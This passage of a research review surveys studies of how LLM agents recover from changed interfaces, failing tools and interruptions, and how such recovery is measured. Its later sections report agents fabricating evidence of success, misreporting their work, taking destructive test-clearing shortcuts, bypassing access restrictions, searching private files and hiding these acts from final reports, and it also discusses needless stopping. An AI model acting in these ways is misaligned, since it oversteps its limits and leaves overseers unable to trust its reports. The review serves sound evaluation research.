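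Other projects rely less on one model's judgement. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) checks every change before any agent runs, then uses separate code to re-check each verdict from saved evidence. For *AdaExploreBench* (2026), three people rated the plausibility of 40 randomly chosen scenarios from its 256 changing ones. In the AGNI study, by contrast, GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the final surprises at least 4 out of 5 for real-world plausibility. That result would be more convincing if people had checked a sample of the ratings.

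The two versions in a pair can also differ in more than the surprise. In the changed version of the Git task, AGNI rebuilt the project's history, simplified the earlier versions and added a named shortcut to the lost edits. These extra changes could make recovery easier, and the gap would then understate the effect of the surprise. Defects4J is stricter and removes every unrelated edit from its bug pairs.

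### Short tasks with one change

The study doesn't test very long tasks. Singh and colleagues limited runs to 32 turns, both when building the tasks and when testing the models. Many of the tasks are also simple by current standards. Gandhi and colleagues report that o3 solved about half of the tasks in their collection on every one of 16 attempts. By comparison, Fan and colleagues accepted a starting task for their training environments only if Claude Opus 5 needed at least 30 turns on average and failed at least half the time.

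Each changed task also contains a single surprise, present before the agent starts, so an agent never has to abandon a belief it confirmed an hour earlier or repair a day's work that depended on it. Singh and colleagues say their results don't establish how agents cope with several changes or with very long tasks.

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on sequences of 16 to 32 related tasks, with the agents keeping notes on what they learned. Between tasks, the researchers changed something the notes could contain, such as where to find a resource, without telling the agents. GPT-6 Astra averaged 77.5 out of 100 over all the tasks but 42.1 on the first task after a change. The corresponding averages were 75.0 and 46.8 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 81.1 and 50.4 for Gemini 4.

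The tasks just after a change may be harder than the others, so these differences are not adaptation gaps. A better comparison comes from a second series of runs, in which agents faced the same tasks and changes but lost their notes after every task. When a change affected where resources were or how they were related, the average advantage from keeping notes fell by 36 points on the next task and had recovered almost completely by the fourth. When it affected which tools could do a job, the advantage fell by about as much and was still 9 points short at the fourth task.

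## Experiments that change an interface before or during a task

An agent's plan can fail even when a tool works correctly, because the tool's instructions are out of date or its buttons have moved. Researchers study this by changing how a tool or screen looks without changing what it does. Most make the change before the agent starts. A few make it partway through the task, when the agent already has good reason to rely on the old way of working.

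### Renamed parameters and look-alike tools

An agent normally uses a tool by writing a function call, which names the tool and gives a value for each parameter. The agent knows the tool only through a written description and list of parameters. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) use "interface drift" to mean changes to this text that don't change what the tool does. They rewrote descriptions, in some cases adding an example with old parameter names. They also renamed or reordered parameters and added a second tool with a similar description.

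The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made the correct call in 300 conversations that each required one.

| Change | Original interface | Changed interface | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten description | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 points |
| Renamed or reordered parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 points |
| One look-alike tool | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 points |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 points |

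Scores on the unaltered tasks varied by a point between runs, so the first two drops could be noise. The model reads the current parameter list just before its only call, so a new name doesn't contradict anything it has seen. Adding a look-alike tool lowered scores more, but each of these tasks originally offered only one tool, so the addition also introduced a choice between tools. An agent that already chooses among fifty tools might lose less.

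Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a program to repair bad calls by checking the tool name, the required parameters and the structure of each call. If the call names no tool, the model chooses again from those available. The program then lists any remaining errors, and the model gets one chance to correct them. This raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on one benchmark, and from 58.0% to 80.5% on a second with more severe changes. Repeating the request reached only 72.7% and 61.0%, so, as in ToolBench-X, telling the model what was wrong helped much more than giving it another attempt.

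Some of this improvement was not recovery, because 10 of the 29 corrected calls on the first benchmark were on tasks that the model had also failed with the original interface. The program can't catch well-formed calls with wrong values, which made up 22 of the model's 85 wrong calls on the changed interface. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points on the second benchmark, which suggests that stronger models are less affected by such changes.

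### Redesigned websites and new software releases

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests agents on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six designs modelled on archived pages from different periods of the web. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every design. When Qwen-3 VL 8B, a model that can read images, worked from screenshots with marked elements, it succeeded on 2.6% to 21.4% of tasks, depending on the design. When it read the pages' code instead, it succeeded on 20.4% to 27.8%.

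Training the text-based model Qwen-3 4B on only the oldest design changed its score on that design from 22.0% to 23.0%, but lowered its score on a modern design from 18.8% to 9.7%. Training on five designs raised its score on a sixth design it had not seen from 23.0% to 29.7%. A model can therefore start a task with outdated assumptions.

A changed interface can also be easier to use. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave agents the same tasks on four releases of six desktop programs, which the agents controlled through code. Both models they tested did better on the newest release of every program than on the oldest. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 33% of tasks on the oldest release and 65% on the newest, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts passed. One task involved a map of national income. On the old release, the agent had to construct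 eleven ranges for the map and failed after 33 turns. The new release could create all the ranges in one operation, and the agent finished in 11 turns. An agent could therefore score the same before and after an update even if the unexpected change hurt its performance a lot, because the easier interface could make up the difference.

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to paired tasks for web pages. It changes one control, such as by replacing a pop-up calendar with a field for typing the date, and keeps the instruction and grader identical. The release includes 82 variants that change exactly one control. However, the published scores combine the variants with the original tasks, so they don't show how much each change affects performance.

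### Pop-ups, crashes and lost connections

Other experiments disturb the agent's work without changing the interface's design. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine disturbances to the 369 desktop tasks of the benchmark OSWorld. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) interrupted 152 tasks in Android apps with events such as battery warnings, permission requests and crashes. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) placed a program between the browser and the website to imitate network and server errors on three existing benchmarks, including WebArena and WebVoyager.

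| Study | Model | Disturbance | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Pop-ups | 24.2% | 10.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Changed screen resolution | 24.2% | 11.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Accidental click | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mixed interruptions | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | AgentCPM-GUI-8B | Mixed interruptions | 59.9% | 27.0% |
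| Kara and colleagues | GPT-4o on WebArena | Network error | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Kara and colleagues | GPT-4o on WebVoyager | Network error | 42% | 2% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B did best of the existing agents that Sun and colleagues tested. Its average success rate over the nine disturbances was 18.1%. They report 18.7% because their average includes the undisturbed tasks. Pop-ups, changed resolution and unexpected login checks caused most of the drop in its success rate. With the accidental click, it solved only about six fewer of the 369 tasks. General-purpose models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer than 10% of the undisturbed tasks, so their scores could not fall much.

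The login checks are a doubtful test of recovery, since they can require a password the agent doesn't know. Sun and colleagues' improved agent raised success on these tasks from 10.5% to 20.2%. But it includes a monitor that can request an environment reset, so the agent may not have overcome the obstacle itself.

The Android results show why the ordinary version needs repeated runs. Gemini solved 122 tasks without interruptions. With interruptions, it failed 32 of those but solved 14 of the 30 it had previously failed. The interruptions are unlikely to have helped, so chance probably explains most of the 14 successes and some of the 32 failures. The net loss of 18 tasks is therefore a better estimate of the interruptions' effect than the 32 failures alone.

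An agent can also succeed by avoiding the problem. Of the tasks it had completed without an interruption, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 96% again when it could dismiss the interruption, but only 41% when it had to carry out the request, for example by installing an update and then returning to the task. Chen and colleagues contrast their live tests with GUI-Robust, an earlier dataset that inserts a picture of a pop-up into a recorded run. GUI-Robust supplies the correct next screen even after a mistake, so an agent never has to recover from its own errors.

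GPT-4o often gave up when it encountered network errors. Its average run on WebArena fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2. Telling it to refresh the page after temporary errors raised its success rate on WebVoyager from 2% to 41%, almost the original level. The same instruction raised success to only 7.1% on WebArena and didn't help on the third benchmark.

### When true evidence goes out of date

If a website is redesigned before the agent first visits it, nothing in the trajectory contradicts what the agent sees. A change during the run is a stricter test because the trajectory then contains observations that were accurate when the agent made them but no longer describe the environment. The agent's past successes can also make a temporary fault seem more likely than a lasting change.

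In one of the Android runs, the app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o reopened the app and returned to the search page, but pressed the search button without retyping the term. Its history still recorded the earlier typing, although the search box now contained a suggested term.

The right response also depends on what changed. Suppose an agent is adding addresses to 200 invoices. The tool find_customer has worked 40 times, but the next call returns only "Request failed".

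| What happened | Right response | Why the alternatives are worse |
|---|---|---|
| The server was briefly busy | Retry the call | The documentation is unchanged, and another tool may hold older addresses |
| A developer renamed the parameter "name" to "full_name" | Re-read the documentation | Every retry fails, and switching abandons a tool that still works |
| The company moved its records to another tool | Switch tools | Every retry fails, and the old tool's documentation still describes the same call |

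The agent can't use the message to tell these cases apart, but it can learn from the results of its attempts. Suppose there is initially an 80% chance that the fault is temporary, a 15% chance that a parameter was renamed and a 5% chance that the records have moved, and that a retry succeeds 70% of the time if the fault is temporary. After one failed retry, the chance of a temporary fault falls to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.15 + 0.05), or 55%. After a second, it falls to 26%, and a renamed parameter becomes the most likely cause, at 55%. It is therefore reasonable to retry once or twice, but not ten times.

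Most existing tests call for only one of these responses. Refreshing handles the temporary web errors, and reading the current parameter list handles the renamed parameters. An agent that always responds the same way can do well on such a test without diagnosing the problem. A better test would show the same error message for all three causes and vary the cause between runs.

### Tools that stop working after many successes

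*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. In the main experiment, an agent handles up to 90 scheduling requests in one session. It has three groups of interchangeable tools, A, B and C, but only one group works at a time, and the other two return only a failure message. Unlike the redesigned interfaces above, these tools do fail, but the agent may have seen them succeed many times first. The tools' descriptions never change, so re-reading them doesn't help.

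Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then makes three copies of the saved session. B keeps working in the first, A works again in the second, and C works for the first time in the third. The table shows the share of requests after this point that each model completed, over 16 sessions.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
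| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Because all three versions continue from the same history, the differences between them are good evidence that the change caused the losses. But a failure after the change shows reliance on stale evidence only if the agent had already adopted B. DeepSeek had adopted B in 12 of 16 sessions, and whenever it missed C in those sessions, it went back to B. MiMo had adopted B in only two sessions, so most of its failures have another explanation.

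In one DeepSeek session, the agent was still relying on group A when its calls failed. It noted "All failed" but never tried another group. Instead, it drafted the meeting email using a time from a supporting tool.

Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, is a poor measure of recovery. It is the product of the shares of calls that go to the working group in each period after a change. An agent that always calls one tool from each group has a share of 1/3 in every period, so after three periods it scores 1/27, or about 4%, despite completing every request. GPT-5.5 often called several groups this way, which wastes calls but protects against a change.

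Telling the models to reuse whatever had just worked and switch groups after a failure raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 14% to 86% and DeepSeek's from 38% to 74%. MiMo and Gemini gained only 2 and 7 points. The instruction reveals the right strategy for this test, but that strategy would be wrong for a server that is briefly busy. In a small further experiment, Ye replaced the unexplained failure with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable, but neither GPT-5.5 nor DeepSeek adapted better. The word "temporarily" may have been part of the problem, since it suggests waiting for the tool to return.

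### A puzzle with changing rules

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines several kinds of change in a grid game. The agent sees only nearby squares and must collect three keys and leave through a door. Conditions such as the reliability of movement can change every 25 steps, the game can move the agent elsewhere every 50, and the agent's abilities change every 100. Moves also sometimes fail by chance, so a failed move does not always mean that something has changed.

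The best of five models won 50% of games on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest. These scores are weak evidence about adaptation because the main results include no games with stable rules to compare against. GPT-5 mini's wins on the smallest grid took 23 steps on average, so many probably ended before the first scheduled change. The game's log can also show "ENV SHIFT", which leaves models with less need to detect the change themselves. Separate experiments isolate single factors but use only five games per setting.

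### Which changes really happened

The desktop study's changes are the most realistic because its agents used actual releases. Ishmam and Marino rebuilt their websites from archived pages, which preserves the general style of each period but not every detail of a real site. Chattopadhyay and colleagues invented their changes, then compared them with 11 entries from the public changelogs of Notion and Stripe. Six entries matched the invented changes to descriptions or parameters, three resembled adding look-alike tools, and two were larger restructurings that the study didn't cover. Eleven entries are too few to show how common each kind of change is.

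The pop-ups and connection errors simulate familiar events. Kara and colleagues chose theirs from studies of web failures published between 2005 and 2011. Chen and colleagues made network and battery problems 71% of their interruptions because they consider them the most common. Ye's changing tools and the grid game are artificial, although real services sometimes change without notice.

Experiments with realistic version changes make them before the agent starts, while those that change the interface during a run use invented changes. Researchers could combine the two by starting an agent on an old version of a website and switching the site to the real next version halfway through. Other agents would use the new version from the beginning, to show how hard it is. If the switched agents did worse, the difference would measure how much outdated evidence from the old version hurt their performance.

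## Observations of recorded runs and of agents in use

Experiments test only the surprises that researchers think of, and ordinary runs contain others. Anyone who reads the trajectories can see where a run went wrong, whether the agent saw the evidence, and whether it retried, diagnosed the problem or gave up, none of which a success rate shows. But the reader has to work out what the fault was. Singh and colleagues already knew the faults when they labelled the stages of recovery in AGNI's tasks, because AGNI had inserted them.

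### Where failed runs went wrong

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, labelled 1,794 runs of coding agents on 89 terminal tasks. The agents combined seven models from 2025 with three harnesses. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, the researchers marked three points: the decisive error, which determined the outcome; lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course; and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of the failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7 and lock-in by about step 12, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16.

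In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, it ran a command that should have found the repository and moved into it. The command failed but printed nothing, just as it does when it works, so the agent built the whole site in the wrong folder. Git first reported at step 23 that the folder was not a repository. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6, but that describes only what this agent did. A better agent might still have recovered at step 23 by moving the finished site into the repository.

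The most common cause of a decisive error was a false premise, meaning an unchecked assumption about the task or the environment (31%). Missing knowledge caused 24%, neglected requirements 15% and external obstacles 9%. One false-premise case was also an interface surprise. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create the folder /srv/shared. It used sudo, a command that grants administrator rights, and the terminal printed "sudo: not found". The error meant only that sudo was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built the folder in its home directory. Its second attempt had already created /srv/shared. The error came from the second part of that command, which ran only if the first part succeeded.

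Because the false premises can be about either the task or the environment, these figures don't show how many failures began with something unexpected in the interface. The failure categories in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* have a similar problem. Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute 72.5% of failures to what happened during the run, such as planning errors and environment disturbances, and 27.5% to the agent's design, such as limited memory. But their environment category includes both disturbances and the agent's failure to detect them. A high count could therefore mean that there were many disturbances or that the agent often failed to detect them.

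### What agents did after an error

Zhao and colleagues also recorded what each failed run mostly consisted of after lock-in.

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
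| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Wrong diagnoses wasted more steps than simple repetition did. This fits the AGNI results, where Grok recognised most surprises but often failed to diagnose them.

Reading only failed runs would make agents look worse at recovery than they are, because a run in which the agent fixes its error usually succeeds. In this study, agents overcame at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs, or about 433 runs. Adding the 1,184 failed runs gives roughly 1,617 runs with an error, of which 27% succeeded. Most of these errors were the agents' own mistakes, so the 27% figure does not measure recovery from interface surprises. It may also be too high, because the researchers excluded runs that timed out or ended abnormally, and an agent stuck on a problem is more likely to run out of time.

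Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents limit the effort they put into a repair. But easy problems take fewer steps to fix, so the figures don't show that stopping earlier would help.

### Evidence that agents saw and did not use

Agents often fail even when they have the information they need. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed multi-agent runs, mostly on research questions, and had Claude find the earliest fault that led to each failure. In the runs with comparable step counts, the median fault appeared 18% of the way through.

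In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the failure. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of these runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued. In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

No response removed the original error completely. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble. The absence of complete fixes is largely a result of how the researchers chose the cases. They included only failed runs and looked for a fault that had led to the failure, which excludes faults that agents had fixed. They mention several errors that agents had repaired before a different fault ruined the run. Only 8 of the 95 original faults came from a tool or the environment, so the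 study is also weak evidence about interface surprises.

Evidence is easier to spot once the outcome is known. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asking whether the run had already locked in. Of the runs it flagged, 82% had locked in, but it flagged at most 29% of all the runs that had locked in. An agent that appears in hindsight to have ignored a clue may have had little reason to single it out at the time.

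Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals in about three quarters of both successful and failed runs. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. For the failed runs, however, they counted only responses before lock-in, and the first signal often came later. Part of the difference therefore probably reflects late signals rather than inattentive agents.

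In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of hindsight by putting a complete solution to each task in the environment. They then counted how often the agent came across the solution and how often it opened or ran it. They tested three models, including gpt-oss-120b.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
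|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (terminal work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

More reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b use the solutions it came across on Terminal-Bench. It used them 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. On AppWorld, it almost never used them at any level of effort.

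These results show that agents can display a highly relevant fact on screen and not act on it, but agents may miss obstacles less often than these results suggest. An error that blocks an agent's work is harder to ignore than a solution it can finish the task without. Some agents may also have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating.

Agents can fail to recover even after a direct warning. *Wink* (2026) describes software that detects misbehaviour in coding agents and sends them instructions to correct it. Of the cases in which agents still did not recover, the largest group (37%) were those in which the agent ignored the instructions.

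### METR's comparison of two generations of models

METR found early evidence that agents were getting better at recovery. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read a random sample of failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a reasoning model released about a year later. They gave each run one label.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
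|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons had grown mainly because models had become more reliable and better at reasoning, using tools and adapting to mistakes. In a debugging task they give as an example, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and never managed to fix the resulting error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke a file with a series of faulty edits, but then rewrote it from scratch and succeeded.

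The drop in repetition from 12 runs to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the models also ran in different harnesses. GPT-4's harness prompted it for one action at a time, while o1's prompted it for six possible actions, three of which had to ignore the current plan, and then picked the one o1 rated highest. This would reduce repetition in almost any model. METR chose that harness partly because o1 seemed to struggle to respond to feedback from its environment. The failures also came from different tasks, since o1 solved more of the easy ones and failed on harder ones.

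The table also shows how failures changed, but not how often either model recovered. It therefore supports the claim that o1 agents got stuck in loops less often, though it doesn't show how much of the growth in time horizons came from adapting to mistakes. Both models are now very old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

Later evidence supports part of the claim. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's runs, varying how much of each run they included. They then divided the successes on Terminal-Bench into those where a particular failure never appeared and those where the agent fixed it.

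| Length of training excerpts, in tokens | Successes without the failure | Successes after fixing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 17 | 61 | 78 |
| About 12,000 | 29 | 82 | 111 |
| About 16,000 | 27 | 83 | 110 |

Lengthening the excerpts from 4,000 tokens to 12,000 added 33 successes, 21 of which involved a recovery. Successes without the failure grew faster, by 71% compared with 34% for those with a recovery, so the model also became better at avoiding the failure. The longest excerpts brought no further gain, and runs with a recovery became longer, which Dang and colleagues interpret as too much persistence.

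Newer commercial agents also recover often when they get clear feedback. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI on turning design files into working websites. The agents recovered from 70.3% of observed errors. In many cases, however, automated checks had returned a diagnosis and the next required action, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the agents would have diagnosed the errors alone.

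None of these studies repeated METR's comparison under equal conditions. Researchers could do so by saving a run just after an error and having an old and a new model continue from that point in the same harness. The difference in success would then measure recovery separately from how often each model makes errors in the first place.

### Reports from people who use agents

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects, rather than benchmark runs in environments that researchers built. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 12% of them, the agent had misread the code or the state of the system. In 23%, it had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. Badly formed commands and tool calls accounted for only 3%.

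The conversation showed a resolution in only 9% of episodes, and in 91% of those, the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. An episode counts only if the developer objected, so the data leave out agents that met a locked folder and quietly dealt with it, as well as developers who gave up and fixed the code by hand. No one knows how many surprises the agents met in the study's sessions, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often agents fix problems unaided.

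*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviews the recovery features that harnesses offer, such as resuming from a saved checkpoint, undoing changes, retrying and keeping logs. It covers 50 systems, 12 of them research prototypes or frameworks. For the other 38, it counts 128 reports of someone using one of these features in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 of these reports, recovered partly in 54 and failed to recover in 45. The outcome was unclear in the remaining 10.

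Features that restore an earlier state did worst. Resuming from a checkpoint led to a full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and undoing changes did so in 1 of 15. One user of the coding agent Aider lost their own unsaved work when they undid a bad edit. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the undo function reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents. Logs did best, with 7 full recoveries and no failures in 25 reports, though it was a person who read the log and repaired the run.

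These figures don't measure a model's ability to adapt, because a model can repeat its mistake after a successful undo, or find another route and never need to undo anything. They also aren't failure rates. Hapuarachchi points out that 98 of the 128 reports rest on GitHub issues alone, which people open when something breaks. The 128 also appear to include at most one report for each combination of system and feature, so a feature with a thousand satisfied users counts the same as one with a single complaint.

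Results were more favourable in a controlled test. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let agents return to an earlier point in a task, with their files and context restored and a note about what had gone wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both succeeded more often when they could go back than when they carried on from the current state or started again with notes. Agents that carried on stopped improving first. The note probably matters, because restoring an old state can restore the plan that failed. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state alone would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures they studied. AgentRewind can't reverse effects outside its folder of files, such as a payment or a sent email.

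### How reliable the labels are

Most of these findings depend on someone deciding what an agent noticed or why it failed, and that someone is often another language model. Researchers usually check such labels with Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects the agreement between two judges for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two language models agreed 80% of the time on whether faulty reasoning had caused a failure, but κ was only 0.17. The formula implies that they would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance.

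| Study | Who assigned the labels | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude drafted them and two people finalised them | κ of 0.78 to 0.94 between the people |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | A language model | On 40 runs, κ of 0.84 with one person and 0.61 between two people |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | Claude | Within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of 88 runs |
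| Tang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 96% correct on whether a problem was resolved, 72% on its cause |
| Hapuarachchi | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, then the author | κ of 0.80 between the models on the strength of evidence |

The first of these checks is the strongest, although both people saw Claude's draft, which may have made their answers more alike. In the second, the model agreed with one expert more closely than two experts agreed with each other, so its labels may reflect that expert's habits. In the last, the κ doesn't cover the finding that matters most here. In 35 cases, the two models agreed that someone had used a recovery feature but disagreed about the outcome.

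Labels for events are generally more reliable than labels for causes. Zhao and colleagues report agreement (κ) of at least 0.94 on when things went wrong and 0.83 on why. Tang and colleagues found that people also had trouble with causes; two researchers gave the same answer only 65% of the time. Judgements about whether an agent diagnosed a surprise therefore deserve less confidence than judgements about whether it retried a command or stopped.

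Human labelers can also miss the real cause of a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched 58 public runs of one multi-agent system and found that 26 had crashed when a content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers had blamed the coordinating agent, which had sent the rejected request, in 4 of those 25 runs and a different agent in the other 21.

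Gupta and Chandwani found that clearer scoring rules improved agreement. They had language models score the same 92 runs with two sets of rules, and κ rose from 0.46 to 0.60 with the rules that experts had written about events visible in the transcript. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests a judge on tool-using runs whose correct labels are already known, so any fault the judge reports in a clean run is a false alarm. Researchers could test a judge on paired tasks in the same way before using it on recorded runs, whose correct labels are unknown.

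## Telling recovery from overstepping a limit

An agent should work around accidental obstacles but respect limits that someone set on purpose. If the grader checks only the final result, an agent that ignores a limit gets the same credit as one that works around an accidental obstacle.

### One error message with two meanings

Suppose the agent that counts log errors tries to save summary.csv, and the terminal shows "Permission denied". The agent could change the folder's permissions with one command and then save the file. Whether that is recovery depends on why the agent lacked permission.

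| | Accident | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A setup script assigned the folder to the wrong user account | An administrator locked the folder during an audit |
| Evidence the agent could find | The instructions put the agent in charge of the folder, and the script's log shows the mistake | A notice in the folder asks people not to change anything until Friday |
| Good response | Restore the permission, save the file and mention the change | Leave the folder alone, report the obstacle and offer to save the file elsewhere |
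| Bad response | Stop, leaving the user without the counts | Change the permission and save the file |
| Verdict if the grader checks only the file | The good response passes | The bad response passes |

If the agent finds no evidence either way, it should ask the user, because answering takes a minute and a wrong guess could spoil the audit.

The same problem arises without a locked folder. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) reports that coding agents often take destructive shortcuts that clear an immediate error, such as a failing test, without fixing its cause. These shortcuts can be mistaken for successes, just like the patches that pass their tests but are still wrong.

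### Testing whether an agent stops

Researchers make some tasks impossible on purpose to test whether agents stop when they should. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected successful runs by several models and removed the tools that all of those runs had used. An agent asked to make a payment, for example, would have no payment tool. Two people checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that about 95% of those were impossible.

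The false continue rate is the share of impossible tasks on which an agent continues instead of stopping. It ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, even though every model had instructions to judge first whether the task was possible. Runs that continued until they failed also used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as runs that stopped.

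An agent that refuses every task has a false continue rate of 0%, so Cheng and colleagues also report success on the original tasks. GPT-5.5 was the best at stopping but solved only 51.1% of the original tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 59.6%, though it also carried on with 54.6% of the impossible tasks. The success rate doesn't show how many of GPT-5.5's failures were needless stops.

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put agents in three situations. The original tool may work on a retry, the agent may have to switch to another tool, or the task may be impossible, in which case the agent should stop and refer the problem to a person. They used the impossible tasks for training but did not score them, because the graders they had adopted give no credit for stopping correctly. They also chose not to reward stopping during training, in case agents learned to give up too early.

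A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point, a justified stop earns s points and anything else earns 0. Let p be the chance that the task is solvable, and c the chance that the agent completes it if so. Stopping then has the higher expected score when:

s(1 − p) > pc

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.5, carrying on scores 0.3 points on average. If s = 1, stopping scores 0.4 on average, so the agent does better by giving up on a task that is probably solvable. If s = 0.5, stopping scores 0.2, so carrying on scores more. If s = 0, the agent never gains by stopping, even when it is almost certain that the task is impossible.

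Small details of a requirement can determine whether a task is impossible. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that four software upgrades in an earlier study had no safe repair only because the repaired program had to reproduce the old output exactly. Similarly, a deliberate lock on /workspace makes the log task impossible only if the user needs the file in that folder.

Tests should also distinguish an agent that reports a problem from one that just stops. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three models software repairs with one test that no correct fix could pass, and told them not to edit the tests. The agents could respond in several ways, including asking for clarification, escalating to a human, refusing and stopping. None of the models edited the protected test in the 46 runs without further pressure. Claude Fable 5.1 escalated in all 13 runs under Zhang's own instructions, but in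 none of the 7 runs under instructions to stop if it found a flawed test. The samples are small, but they suggest that the wording of the instructions can determine whether an agent reports a problem.

A grader can penalise side effects only if it checks more than the requested result. *UndoBench* (2026) gives the example of a payment service that charges a customer but loses the confirmation, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice. A grader that checks only whether the customer has paid would pass this run, but counting the charges in the service's records would reveal the mistake.

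### How agents respond to ordinary errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary errors lead agents into unsafe behaviour when nobody is trying to mislead them. They gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file, and simulated one of seven errors, including a missing file, a denied permission and a web page that no longer existed. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-5 in four harnesses, with smaller samples from models such as Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20.

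A "meltdown" in this study is unsafe behaviour in response to such an error. Examples include searching through unrelated private files, bypassing an access restriction, contacting strangers for help and making false claims about the result. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one behaviour that a judging model rated medium or high severity. The same judge found only one such behaviour in 406 successful runs without errors, which is strong evidence that the errors triggered the rest. The agents' final reports omitted 41% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours.

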